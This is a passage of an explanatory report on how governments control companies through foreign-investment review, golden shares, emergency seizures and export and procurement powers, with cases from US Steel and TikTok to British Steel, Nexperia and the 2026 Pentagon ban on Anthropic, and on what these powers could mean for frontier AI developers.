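The Treasury chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which is made up of nine departments and White House offices. Companies can usually choose whether to notify it of a deal. If they file a short declaration, the committee responds within 30 days. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days, which can lead to an investigation of up to 45 more and, in extraordinary cases, a 15-day extension. The president then has 15 days to decide. The committee investigates deals that involve critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government unless officials find that the deals will not harm national security.

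The deadlines are less strict than they appear. If the committee raises a problem late in the process, the companies can restart the review period by withdrawing their notice and filing a new one. According to CFIUS, companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices they filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of those 61.

Companies file voluntarily because a cleared deal is normally safe from later review. The committee can call in an unfiled deal at any time, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. Officials found thousands of possible cases in 2025, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Filing is compulsory for some investments in companies with sensitive technology, and for some large stakes taken by investors partly owned by a foreign government.

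The committee may impose conditions only to address security risks that arise from the deal itself, but those conditions can govern a company's internal operations. In 2025 they included separate computer networks, limits on sharing technical information with the investor, a government-approved security officer or director, and advance approval for visits by foreign nationals. Some companies had to promise to keep supplying the government for a set period or to consult officials before certain business decisions.

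At the end of 2025 the government was monitoring 234 sets of conditions through company reports, outside auditors and inspections. Officials made 40 site visits that year. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* lists 79 visits and five fines for 2024. Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* attributes the drop in several such indicators partly to government shutdowns, and says signing fewer agreements also fits the Trump administration's policy of speeding up investment.

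If officials think no condition would be enough, they can refer the deal to the president, who ordered the foreign owner to sell in two cases filed in 2025. CFIUS starts by deciding whether to allow a deal and often ends up with the power to direct parts of the company.

### What the Ralls case gave companies

Congress has barred courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal, but the Constitution still requires a fair procedure. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012 without notifying CFIUS. One site was close to a Navy training area. The committee stopped construction, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell.

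In July 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the order had deprived Ralls of its property without due process, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). The government must tell a company what it intends to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but it can withhold classified evidence. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* calls the ruling very narrow, because a company still cannot challenge the president's finding that a deal threatens national security. Ralls settled with the government the following year and did not keep the wind farms.

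A company with a large foreign investor could therefore insist on seeing some of the government's reasons but, unlike MetLife, could not ask a judge to decide whether they were good.

### Where "critical infrastructure" widens the committee's reach

Before 2018 CFIUS could review a deal only if it might give a foreigner control of an American business. Congress then let it review some smaller stakes as well. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) applies this wider power to companies that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

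A small stake in such a company is open to review if it comes with any of certain rights. FindLaw's *Covered investment* lists these as access to important non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. The Treasury gives the example of a foreign company that buys 4 percent of a business servicing the control system of a large oil pipeline. The stake is reviewable because the investor will see the system's source code. A foreigner who invests through an American-run fund and gets none of these rights is normally not subject to the rules.

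For small foreign stakes, US investment-review rules (31 CFR Part 800) define "critical infrastructure" through a list in an appendix. The list covers much of the power grid, large pipelines and refineries, ports and some payment systems. It includes a data centre only if it sits at the landing point of an undersea cable. A training site in Texas would not qualify, although a power plant on the same campus that fed the regional grid probably would.

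The list also shows how one form of state control can lead to another. It covers manufacturers that filled an order rated DX, the higher of the two priority ratings, in the past 24 months or received Title III money in the past five years. Ordinary commercial products don't count. But the regulation defines manufacturing to include producing something "virtually", so a developer that used Title III money to build a special model for the military might be covered.

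If the president named AI as a seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, the appendix listing the infrastructure covered by CFIUS's power to review non-controlling investments would not change until the Treasury amended it. Most frontier developers probably come under that power anyway because of the data they hold. The regulations count health information on more than a million identifiable people as sensitive, and people often tell popular chatbots about their illnesses.

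### The golden share in US Steel

In December 2023 Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel for about $14 billion. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, and both companies sued, claiming he had done so for political reasons. Trump ordered a new review and approved the deal on 13 June, after the companies had signed a security agreement and accepted a golden share, which lets a government veto specified decisions without owning a majority of the company.

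Nippon promised to invest $11 billion in US Steel, to keep it incorporated in the United States and to put American citizens in key posts. The government may appoint one independent director. The Butler Eagle carried a list of the decisions it can veto:

- reducing the investment that Nippon promised
- changing US Steel's name or moving its headquarters
- closing or idling plants
- moving production or jobs out of the country
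- buying competing American businesses
- certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign supplies

Nippon had argued that these rights should end after three or four years, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials insisted that they be permanent, according to The Spokesman-Review. While Trump is president, US Steel's charter requires written consent from him or someone he chooses. Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) reports that the charter then passes the veto to the Treasury and Commerce Departments. A White House official said later presidents could also take over the veto themselves.

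The law firm Cravath calls the golden share a significant departure from the committee's usual practice, though it notes that earlier approvals also gave the government board rights and vetoes. The vetoes in those deals normally protected military supplies or kept secrets from the buyer. The golden share also covers US Steel's name, and it is difficult to see how a change of name could threaten national security. Nippon agreed to the terms because the president could otherwise have blocked the deal, and a company that has signed such terms is poorly placed to challenge them in court.

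Officials used the arrangement within three months. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which had about 800 workers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Lutnick told the chief executive the government would use its veto, and the company dropped the plan. The government does not seem to have issued a formal veto then or since.

### TikTok and MineOne

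TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, bought the American app Musical.ly in 2017 without clearing the purchase with CFIUS. Three years later, after the app had become TikTok, Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American business. ByteDance challenged the order in court, then spent years negotiating an agreement instead. It offered to store American data with the software company Oracle, to accept a board that the government approved, and to let officials shut the app down if it broke certain promises.

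The Biden administration rejected this, mainly because it did not think it could check that ByteDance was complying. The government told a court that the source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle expected to need three years to review it. Monitoring a frontier model would be similarly difficult, since nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights.

CFIUS had started the process, but finishing it took a law, passed by Congress in April 2024, that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Trump delayed enforcement several times. A year after the ruling, a joint venture took over TikTok's American business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent.

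MineOne, a cryptocurrency company with Chinese owners, bought land in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2022 and installed computers on the site, which is within a mile of an air force base that controls nuclear missiles. CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, learned of the purchase from a tip. On 13 May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne to remove its equipment within 90 days and sell the land within 120. He used a power over property near sensitive sites, which could also apply to a foreign company that wanted to build an AI data centre beside a base.

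### Defence contractors with foreign owners

The Pentagon has a second set of rules for companies that need access to classified information. A company cannot get a facility clearance while a foreign owner could influence how it handles that information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decides what the company has to change, and it requires stricter measures when the foreign owner has more power over the company.

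If a foreign investor holds a minority stake and cannot appoint a director, the board may only have to pass a resolution excluding the investor from classified work. A foreign company that owns the whole business usually has two options. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps a place on the board, but cleared American directors supervise security and the owner's access to information. The British company BAE Systems runs its American business this way. The government must generally make a further finding before a company under this kind of agreement can see the most sensitive secrets. A proxy agreement is stricter. The owner hands its voting rights to government-approved American citizens and keeps little beyond the profits and a say in the largest decisions, such as selling the company.

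Unlike CFIUS, the agency can act without a new deal. It can suspend a clearance whenever a company's ownership changes or the company stops following the agreement. A company can refuse the terms and give up classified work, so the rules bind only companies that want the contracts, as OpenAI and other frontier developers do.

### Intel and the stakes that needed no foreign deal

On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. Two weeks later the government agreed to take 9.9 percent of the company, and Tan kept his job. The government paid about $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, using money that Intel was already due to receive under the 2022 CHIPS Act and a military chip programme.

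The government got no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent of the company if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, which makes such a sale less attractive. The government has almost no formal say at Intel despite investing billions of dollars, while its single share in US Steel, for which it paid nothing, lets it veto plant closures. Its informal influence at Intel is harder to measure, but the president recently tried to remove the chief executive, who will probably listen to officials as a result.

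CFIUS had no part in the Intel deal because no foreign buyer was involved. Critics doubted that the subsidy law allowed the government to take shares, but Intel's consent made the deal harder to challenge. The government has since bought stakes in several mining companies, and the Pentagon had already used Title III money to take a stake in one before the Intel deal.

### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

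On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Under one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) noted that he and Trump rarely agreed.

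In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was proposing that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). OpenAI hoped to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over whether ordinary Americans would share in the profits (Wang, *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). As of early December, no frontier developer seems to have handed over shares.

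A gift of 5 percent of a company's ordinary shares would give the government much less control than the US Steel arrangement does, and perhaps none. Any special rights attached to the shares, such as a veto over moving data centres abroad or changing the company's safety rules, would matter more than the percentage. To obtain such rights, a president would need the company's agreement or a new law.

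### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review company purchases, including one British company's purchase of another, and call in a deal for up to five years after it closes. Buyers must notify the government before taking more than 25 percent of a company in any of 17 sensitive areas. AI is one of them, but the definition covers only certain uses, such as tracking people, robotics and cybersecurity. Ministers can still call in other AI deals.

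Britain's National Security and Investment Act covers assets and ideas as well as companies. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese company, and they could presumably block a licence for model weights in the same way. British courts have been about as deferential to the government as American ones. Ministers ordered the investment firm LetterOne, which had Russian shareholders under sanctions, to sell a small broadband company, and the firm lost its High Court challenge in 2024.

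In the EU, national governments decide whether to allow an investment, and the European Commission only gives an opinion. The first EU regulation on screening did not require countries to screen investments. In December 2025, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a revision that requires every member state to screen investments in a common list of sectors, including AI and semiconductors. It also extends screening to investors based in one EU country but controlled from outside the Union.

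### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web, writes reports and carries out other tasks. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark, then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, which let it avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI. Meta bought Butterfly Effect in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

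Chinese officials began investigating Meta's purchase of Manus soon after it was announced. In the spring the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered Meta to reverse the purchase on national security grounds. Meta said the deal had fully complied with the law, but it obeyed the order. By June it had cut its operational and data links with Manus, as Lee (2026) reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*.

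*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that in August Manus also told some customers to back up their work before it deleted everything they had created since the sale. The founders are running the company again, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that its future ownership is unsettled. The Chinese technology company Tencent may become the largest shareholder.

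CFIUS would have struggled to claim jurisdiction over a case like this, in which a company from one foreign country buys a company based in another. Beijing treated Manus as Chinese because of where its founders and technology came from, and moving the headquarters did not change that. An order like this also cannot fully reverse an AI deal. Meta could delete data and return shares, but its engineers would keep whatever they had learned in six months.

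### What review could demand of frontier developers

Several American developers have taken money from foreign governments' funds. Anthropic's investors include the Qatar Investment Authority, Singapore's GIC, and the Emirati fund MGX, which also owns part of TikTok's American business. MGX and the Japanese company SoftBank have both invested in OpenAI, and SoftBank owns more than a tenth of it. xAI raised money from Qatar and MGX before it became part of SpaceX. Google DeepMind instead gets its funding from its publicly listed parent company.

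CFIUS normally cannot review small stakes that come without a board seat, technical access or a say in decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in 2025 that the company would look for purely financial investment from the Gulf. That limits both foreign influence over the company and what CFIUS can ask. A stake as large as SoftBank's is more likely to come with rights that CFIUS could examine. Outsiders cannot tell which of these investments CFIUS has already cleared, because the law makes filings confidential.

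If a foreign investor did get such rights, CFIUS could demand that the developer keep its weights and training methods from the investor, store them only in the United States, admit government inspectors and accept an approved security director. It could also ask for guaranteed supply to federal agencies, which the Pentagon would have liked from Anthropic in February 2026. An order to drop the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would be much harder to justify, since those limits have nothing to do with who owns the shares. After US Steel, though, a developer waiting for approval can't count on officials to limit their demands to ownership concerns, so its best protection is not to need the investment.

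Foreigners who buy ordinary shares on a stock exchange get no private information and no board seat, so CFIUS has nothing to review unless one of them builds up a large stake. Early investors usually lose their special rights when a company lists. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 with a structure that leaves outside shareholders almost no control, so a foreign buyer could hardly take it over through the market.

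The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review only transactions that involve a "foreign person," so it has no authority over a wholly American developer, even one whose models are dangerous or found to be critical infrastructure. The test is based on nationality rather than residence. If a founder who controlled a developer were not an American national, the developer itself would be a foreign person, and the committee could review its purchases of other American companies. To control a wholly American developer, the government would have to use its own contracts, get the owners to agree to a stake, or use other powers.

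## Emergency powers and the seizure of companies

American presidents have also taken over companies without their owners' consent, mostly in wartime. These takeovers gave the government possession, the fourth degree of control. Officials ran the business while the owners kept their shares and usually a right to payment. Since 1952 a president has almost always needed a statute to do this, and only a few of the statutes that once allowed it are still in force.

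### Railways and telephones in the First World War

By late 1917 war freight had jammed the railways in the eastern United States, and the competing companies were failing to coordinate their traffic. President Woodrow Wilson took over most of the network on 28 December, using a 1916 army spending law that let him control transport systems in wartime. He put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. McAdoo ran the lines as one system and raised wages and freight rates. In May 1918 he replaced the railway presidents with federal managers, many of them officers of the same companies.

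In March 1918 Congress granted the owners of each railway an annual payment based on the railway's average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government bore the losses, which came to more than $1 billion. The same law required federal control to end within 21 months of the peace. Railway unions campaigned for permanent public ownership, but Congress returned the lines to their owners on 1 March 1920, under stricter regulation.

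In July 1918 Congress let Wilson take over telephones and telegraphs too. Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who had long wanted the Post Office to own them, controlled both from 1 August. Officials relied on AT&T's managers to keep running most of the telephone system, and a contract with the government covered the company's interest and dividends, so its shareholders arguably did well out of the arrangement. Burleson raised long-distance rates, and in 1919 the Supreme Court held that states could not stop him. The government returned the networks to the companies after a year.

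### Plant seizures in the Second World War

In the Second World War the government mostly seized plants to end labour disputes. In June 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt sent soldiers to North American Aviation's factory near Los Angeles, where a strike had stopped work on military aircraft. The Army reopened the factory within days and returned it in early July.

A 1940 conscription law let the government take over a plant that refused defence orders. In June 1943 the War Labor Disputes Act also let the president seize plants and mines where a labour dispute threatened war production. The Act made it a crime to encourage a strike in a seized plant and required the government to return each plant within 60 days after normal production resumed.

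John Blackman's 1967 book *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* counts about 70 seizures of this kind between the Civil War and 1952, most of them in the Second World War. Justice Felix Frankfurter compiled a list for a Supreme Court case in 1952. He found that Roosevelt had ordered 12 seizures before the 1943 Act, only three of them under an existing statute.

An Army or Navy officer typically arrived with a small staff, put up notices and told the existing managers to carry on. Many companies kept their profits under an agreement with the department in charge. Leaving the managers in place worked badly when they refused to cooperate. The retailer Montgomery Ward would not obey the War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes, and in April 1944 two soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office. The Army seized more of the company's stores that December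 and kept them until October 1945. A federal judge ruled that the 1943 Act did not cover a retailer, an appeals court disagreed, and the Army left before the Supreme Court could rule.

### The steel mills and the three categories

In 1952, during the Korean War, a federal board recommended a pay rise for steelworkers, and the steel companies refused it unless the government let them raise prices. With a strike due on 9 April, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next day and invited it to overrule him, but Congress took no action.

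The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's opinion held that a president's power to seize property must come from a statute or the Constitution. The government admitted that it had not followed either of the two seizure statutes then available. Black found nothing in the president's constitutional role, including his command of the armed forces, that let him seize private companies to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

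All six justices in the majority wrote their own opinions. Later courts have relied most on the one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by what Congress had decided about them:

- If Congress has expressly or implicitly authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger will rarely win.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on events and Congress's silence may help him.
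- If the act conflicts with what Congress has expressly or implicitly decided, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson thought the steel seizure went against the will of Congress, which put the president's power at its "lowest ebb". Congress had passed seizure statutes with conditions that Truman had not met, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected a general presidential power to seize plants in labour disputes. The three dissenters thought a president could keep steel production going in an emergency until Congress acted, and they cited many earlier seizures.

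Jackson's scheme is hardest to apply when Congress has been silent, because judges have to decide what the silence means. In 1981 the Supreme Court treated Congress's long tolerance of presidential settlements with foreign governments as a form of approval, and let the government suspend American companies' claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran. But Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse in 1953 and kept only narrower seizure laws, so a president's power to seize an AI developer without a statute would probably be at its lowest ebb too.

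### What the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, even for a few months. In 1943 the government seized most of the country's coal mines because of a strike and held them from May to October. One owner, the Pewee Coal Company, sued for its losses. The government replied that the seizure had been a formality, since the company's own managers had kept running the mine. In 1951 the Supreme Court disagreed, noting that officials had required the managers to act as government agents and the American flag to be flown over the mines.

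Pewee recovered only $2,241.46, the extra pay that the War Labor Board had ordered for workers during the seizure. Four justices thought the government should bear all the operating losses of a business it takes over. Justice Stanley Reed, whose vote decided the case, thought it should bear only the losses its control had caused.

The government could owe much more to a company whose customers left. During the war the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the owner had to stop serving the public. The Supreme Court held in 1949 that the government had to compensate the owner for the value of the lost customer routes as well as for the building and machines.

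A company may not be able to recover any money if the seizure was unlawful, because the government does not normally have to pay for what officials do without authority. In the steel case, the Supreme Court gave this doubt as a reason to rule on the seizure immediately instead of leaving the companies to sue for money later.

### The statutes that remain

| Statute | Trigger | What officials may do | Duration | Main checks |
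|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Block, prohibit or direct dealings in property with a foreign interest | One year, renewable without limit | Courts; a law ending the emergency, which the president can veto |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Proclaimed war or national emergency for radio; war or threat of war for wires | Close or take over stations, networks and some devices | The emergency; for wires, up to six months after the war or threat ends | Courts; compensation |
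| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War, or the energy secretary's finding of an electricity emergency | Order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity | Set in each order; 90 days, renewable, if it conflicts with environmental law | Rehearing by the department, then a federal appeals court |
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A company fails to fill a compulsory order for the armed forces | Take over and operate the plant | No limit in the statute | Courts; compensation |

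### IEEPA after the tariff ruling

IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property, and courts have read that requirement broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because foreigners stood to benefit from them. A freeze can force an organisation to close, but the owner keeps title to the assets. The president can confiscate property under IEEPA only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved in the hostilities or attack.

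Congress has also exempted personal communications and "informational materials", such as books, films and news, from IEEPA, whatever their format. In 2020 the Commerce Department tried to use IEEPA to ban TikTok from app stores, and two federal judges blocked it, largely because the app's videos were informational materials. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is uncertain whether the exemption covers model weights sent abroad. If it does, IEEPA would do little to stop a developer from sharing its models with foreigners. The government could argue that weights are more like machinery than books, since no one can read them.

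The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA again when it ruled against President Trump's tariffs, which he had justified by declaring emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The statute lists nine things a president may do, including "direct and compel", and none of them raises revenue. The Court declined to define how far "regulate" otherwise reaches, so the ruling does not affect asset freezes or trade bans.

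Chief Justice Roberts also rejected the government's argument that judges should read emergency statutes generously. Writing for three justices, he quoted Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". An IEEPA emergency that President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran is still in force, and presidents can put old emergencies to new uses. President Biden's officials relied on a 2015 emergency when they proposed in 2024 that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training powerful AI models.

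The courts are a slow check on emergency powers. Several lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and importers kept paying the tariffs until the Supreme Court ruled.

### Radio stations and wires

Section 706 of the Communications Act is codified at 47 U.S.C. 606. The literal wording of its radio clause, which the Institute for Law & AI calls section 606(c), might cover most computers. A separate clause covers wire communications, which would presumably include internet cables. That clause is harder to invoke because the president must proclaim a state or threat of war. Congress can also end the control early by a resolution that he cannot veto.

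An owner who rejects the president's offer of compensation receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. Days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt used the section to authorise a federal board to close or take over stations, so the Institute for Law & AI's claim that presidents have never used the radio clause is probably too strong.

### Data centres' backup generators

The electricity power is the one officials have used most recently on data centres. The energy secretary can invoke it without a presidential declaration by finding that demand has jumped or that electricity or generating capacity is short. In January 2026 a winter storm threatened blackouts across much of the country. On 24 January, Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* at the request of the Texas grid operator. According to the order, data centres and other large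 sites had tens of gigawatts of backup generation.

The order let the operator tell these sites to run their backup generators as a last resort before or during forced power cuts, and it required the sites to comply. It exempted generators at hospitals, emergency call centres, water plants and defence sites, and it expired after three days. The operator had to report every generator it used within a day. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) describes a similar order of 26 January for PJM, the largest American grid operator, which ran until the end of the month. Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, also received one.

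These orders let officials direct data centre owners for a short time and for one purpose. They took no computing power from the owners and gave officials no say over what the computers did. The main objection was pollution, because many backup generators burn diesel. In *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, Wittenberg (2026) reported that the orders put grid reliability ahead of air pollution rules and might expose nearby communities to dangerous emissions.

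A company that objects to an order must first ask the department for a rehearing, so the official who signed the order gets the first chance to correct it. NRG, a power company, asked for a rehearing over the winter orders, and Wright granted its request on 4 February (Department of Energy, 2026). A company can then go to a federal appeals court, but a three-day order will have ended long before the judges hear the case.

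The Department of Energy used the power again in *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), which covered PJM's backup generators after the grid operator asked for help in May. Since May 2025 the department has also repeatedly renewed a 90-day order that keeps a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closing date. A president who wanted lasting influence over data centres' electricity could try repeated renewals too, although the energy secretary would need to justify a new emergency finding each time.

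### The surviving plant-seizure law

The provision now at 50 U.S.C. 3816 comes from a 1948 conscription law and is one of the two seizure statutes that Truman did not follow in 1952. The president can place a compulsory order with any company whose plant, mine or other facility can make what the armed forces need. Congress must have authorised the purchase, and the goods must be exclusively for military or nuclear weapons use. If the company refuses, delivers late or demands an unreasonable price, the president can immediately take over the facility and have the government run it. Managers who wilfully refuse risk up to three years in prison.

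The 1948 law resembles the priority orders of the Defense Production Act but adds seizure as a penalty, and it needs no declared emergency. Another law allows similar seizures during war or when war is imminent. Presidents do not seem to have used the 1948 law to seize a plant since the steel case, so its limits are largely untested. In Jackson's terms, a president who met its conditions would act with Congress's approval, which Truman could not claim. A company would then have to dispute whether those conditions were met, for example whether the government had offered a reasonable price or the item was only for military use.

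### British Steel, from orders to ownership

The United Kingdom took ownership of British Steel 15 months after it began giving the company orders. The Chinese group Jingye had bought British Steel, including its works at Scunthorpe in northern England, in 2020. In March 2025 Jingye rejected an offer of £500 million towards replacing the site's two blast furnaces, the last in the country, with electric ones. It said it was losing £700,000 a day and began consulting on closure. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) records that officials advised ministers on 28 March not to stop the company from closing the furnaces. Three days later they learned that the site might run out of raw materials. Blast furnaces are costly and difficult to restart once they cool down, so ministers decided to intervene.

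The UK Parliament met on Saturday 12 April 2025 and passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* the same day. The Act applies when a minister thinks that steelmaking assets in England may go out of use and that keeping them in use is in the public interest. The minister can then order the company to sign contracts, make payments, appoint directors or stay out of insolvency proceedings. If the company disobeys, or seems likely to, the minister can enter by force and do anything with the assets that the company could do. Disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The Act allows compensation but does not require it, and it has no expiry date. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* criticised it for letting ministers make what amounts to law without scrutiny by Parliament.

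Officials were on site that evening. They barred Jingye's representatives from the premises and blocked their access to the company's accounts, although Jingye still owned every share. British Steel soon had an interim chief executive. The furnaces stayed lit, but on 25 April the site was within a day of running short of iron ore pellets. Ministers had issued 17 instructions by the end of January 2026.

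The rescue achieved its immediate aim, but by the end of January the government had spent £377 million, nearly all of it on the company's running costs, and output had missed its targets in almost every week. The money counts as a debt that British Steel will probably never repay. The National Audit Office found that the department had intervened "without a clear exit strategy". In April 2025 a minister promised to repeal the law as quickly as possible, but in early 2026 the government still said it would decide on repeal after finding a solution (UK Parliament).

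Ministers had hoped to find a private partner for British Steel, but in 2026 Parliament passed a second law that allowed nationalisation if it met a public interest test, and the government took ownership on 16 July. By then the intervention had cost £555 million, according to Manx Radio's *British Steel taken into public ownership*. In the debate that day, recorded in Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), a minister said the government would appoint an independent valuer in the autumn to decide how much compensation Jingye should get, "and that could be nil".

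Jingye says that it lost all control and economic benefit on the first day, and that the government refused reasonable compensation because the company had "no value" (AAP, an Australian news agency). The government can reply that a business losing £700,000 a day was worth little to anyone. Arnoldi (2026) reported in *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* that in late August Jingye was still demanding payment under international law.

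### Nexperia and the limits of a veto

The Dutch government tried a milder form of control on Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen that belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech and makes cheap, simple chips that most cars need. On 30 September 2025 Vincent Karremans, the economy minister, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the government had never used in this way. He feared that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, was moving technology and production out of Europe.

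For up to a year, Nexperia needed the minister's approval to move assets, intellectual property, operations or staff, and he could block or reverse its decisions. Its factories otherwise worked as usual. This was permission on the scale of control, as the minister could not use it to run the company or order it to make chips.

A separate court case had more effect on who ran the company. Some of Nexperia's managers asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, to act against Zhang. In early October the court suspended him and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator, so Wingtech still owned those shares but could no longer vote them. Court papers showed that American officials had warned the Dutch in June that Nexperia might face US export restrictions if Zhang stayed in charge.

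The Dutch order did not cover what happened in China, where a plant in Dongguan packaged about 70 percent of Nexperia's chips. On 4 October Beijing banned the plant from exporting them. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda cut production. Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen then stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan, and the Chinese branch stopped following its instructions. The minister could veto the head office's decisions, but he could not get the chips out of China.

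Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks into its one-year term, after China had started to allow some exports again. But in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended, so Wingtech still could not control the company it owned.

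## Procurement bans and export-control orders used on AI developers in 2026

In 2026 the US government used its position as a customer and its control over exports against Anthropic. In late February it barred the company from government work, and in June it required the company to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Neither power depends on whether a company counts as critical infrastructure. The government did not seize any AI developer or send one a compulsory order under the Defense Production Act that year, though the defence secretary had threatened Anthropic with such an order.

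### Two laws for excluding a supplier

A government can usually stop buying from a supplier it dislikes. Congress passed two laws that let officials keep a supplier out of other contractors' work as well as the government's own purchases, because a hostile supplier might hide something in government computer systems, possibly through another company's product. The Pentagon used both laws against Anthropic.

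| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any federal agency, for that agency's purchases |
| The risk it covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| Warning to the supplier | None required | Notice and 30 days to respond, except in urgent cases |
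| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court, with limits on review | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful (25 September 2026); request for rehearing pending in mid-November |

Both laws require officials to find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one publicly reported use of either law before 2026. In September 2025 the director of national intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties, from intelligence contracts. No court had interpreted either law, and officials were not known to have used either one on an American company.

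### The ban on Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon had gone well until late 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons applied throughout.

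At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act or designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that depended on it six months to switch and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help them. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

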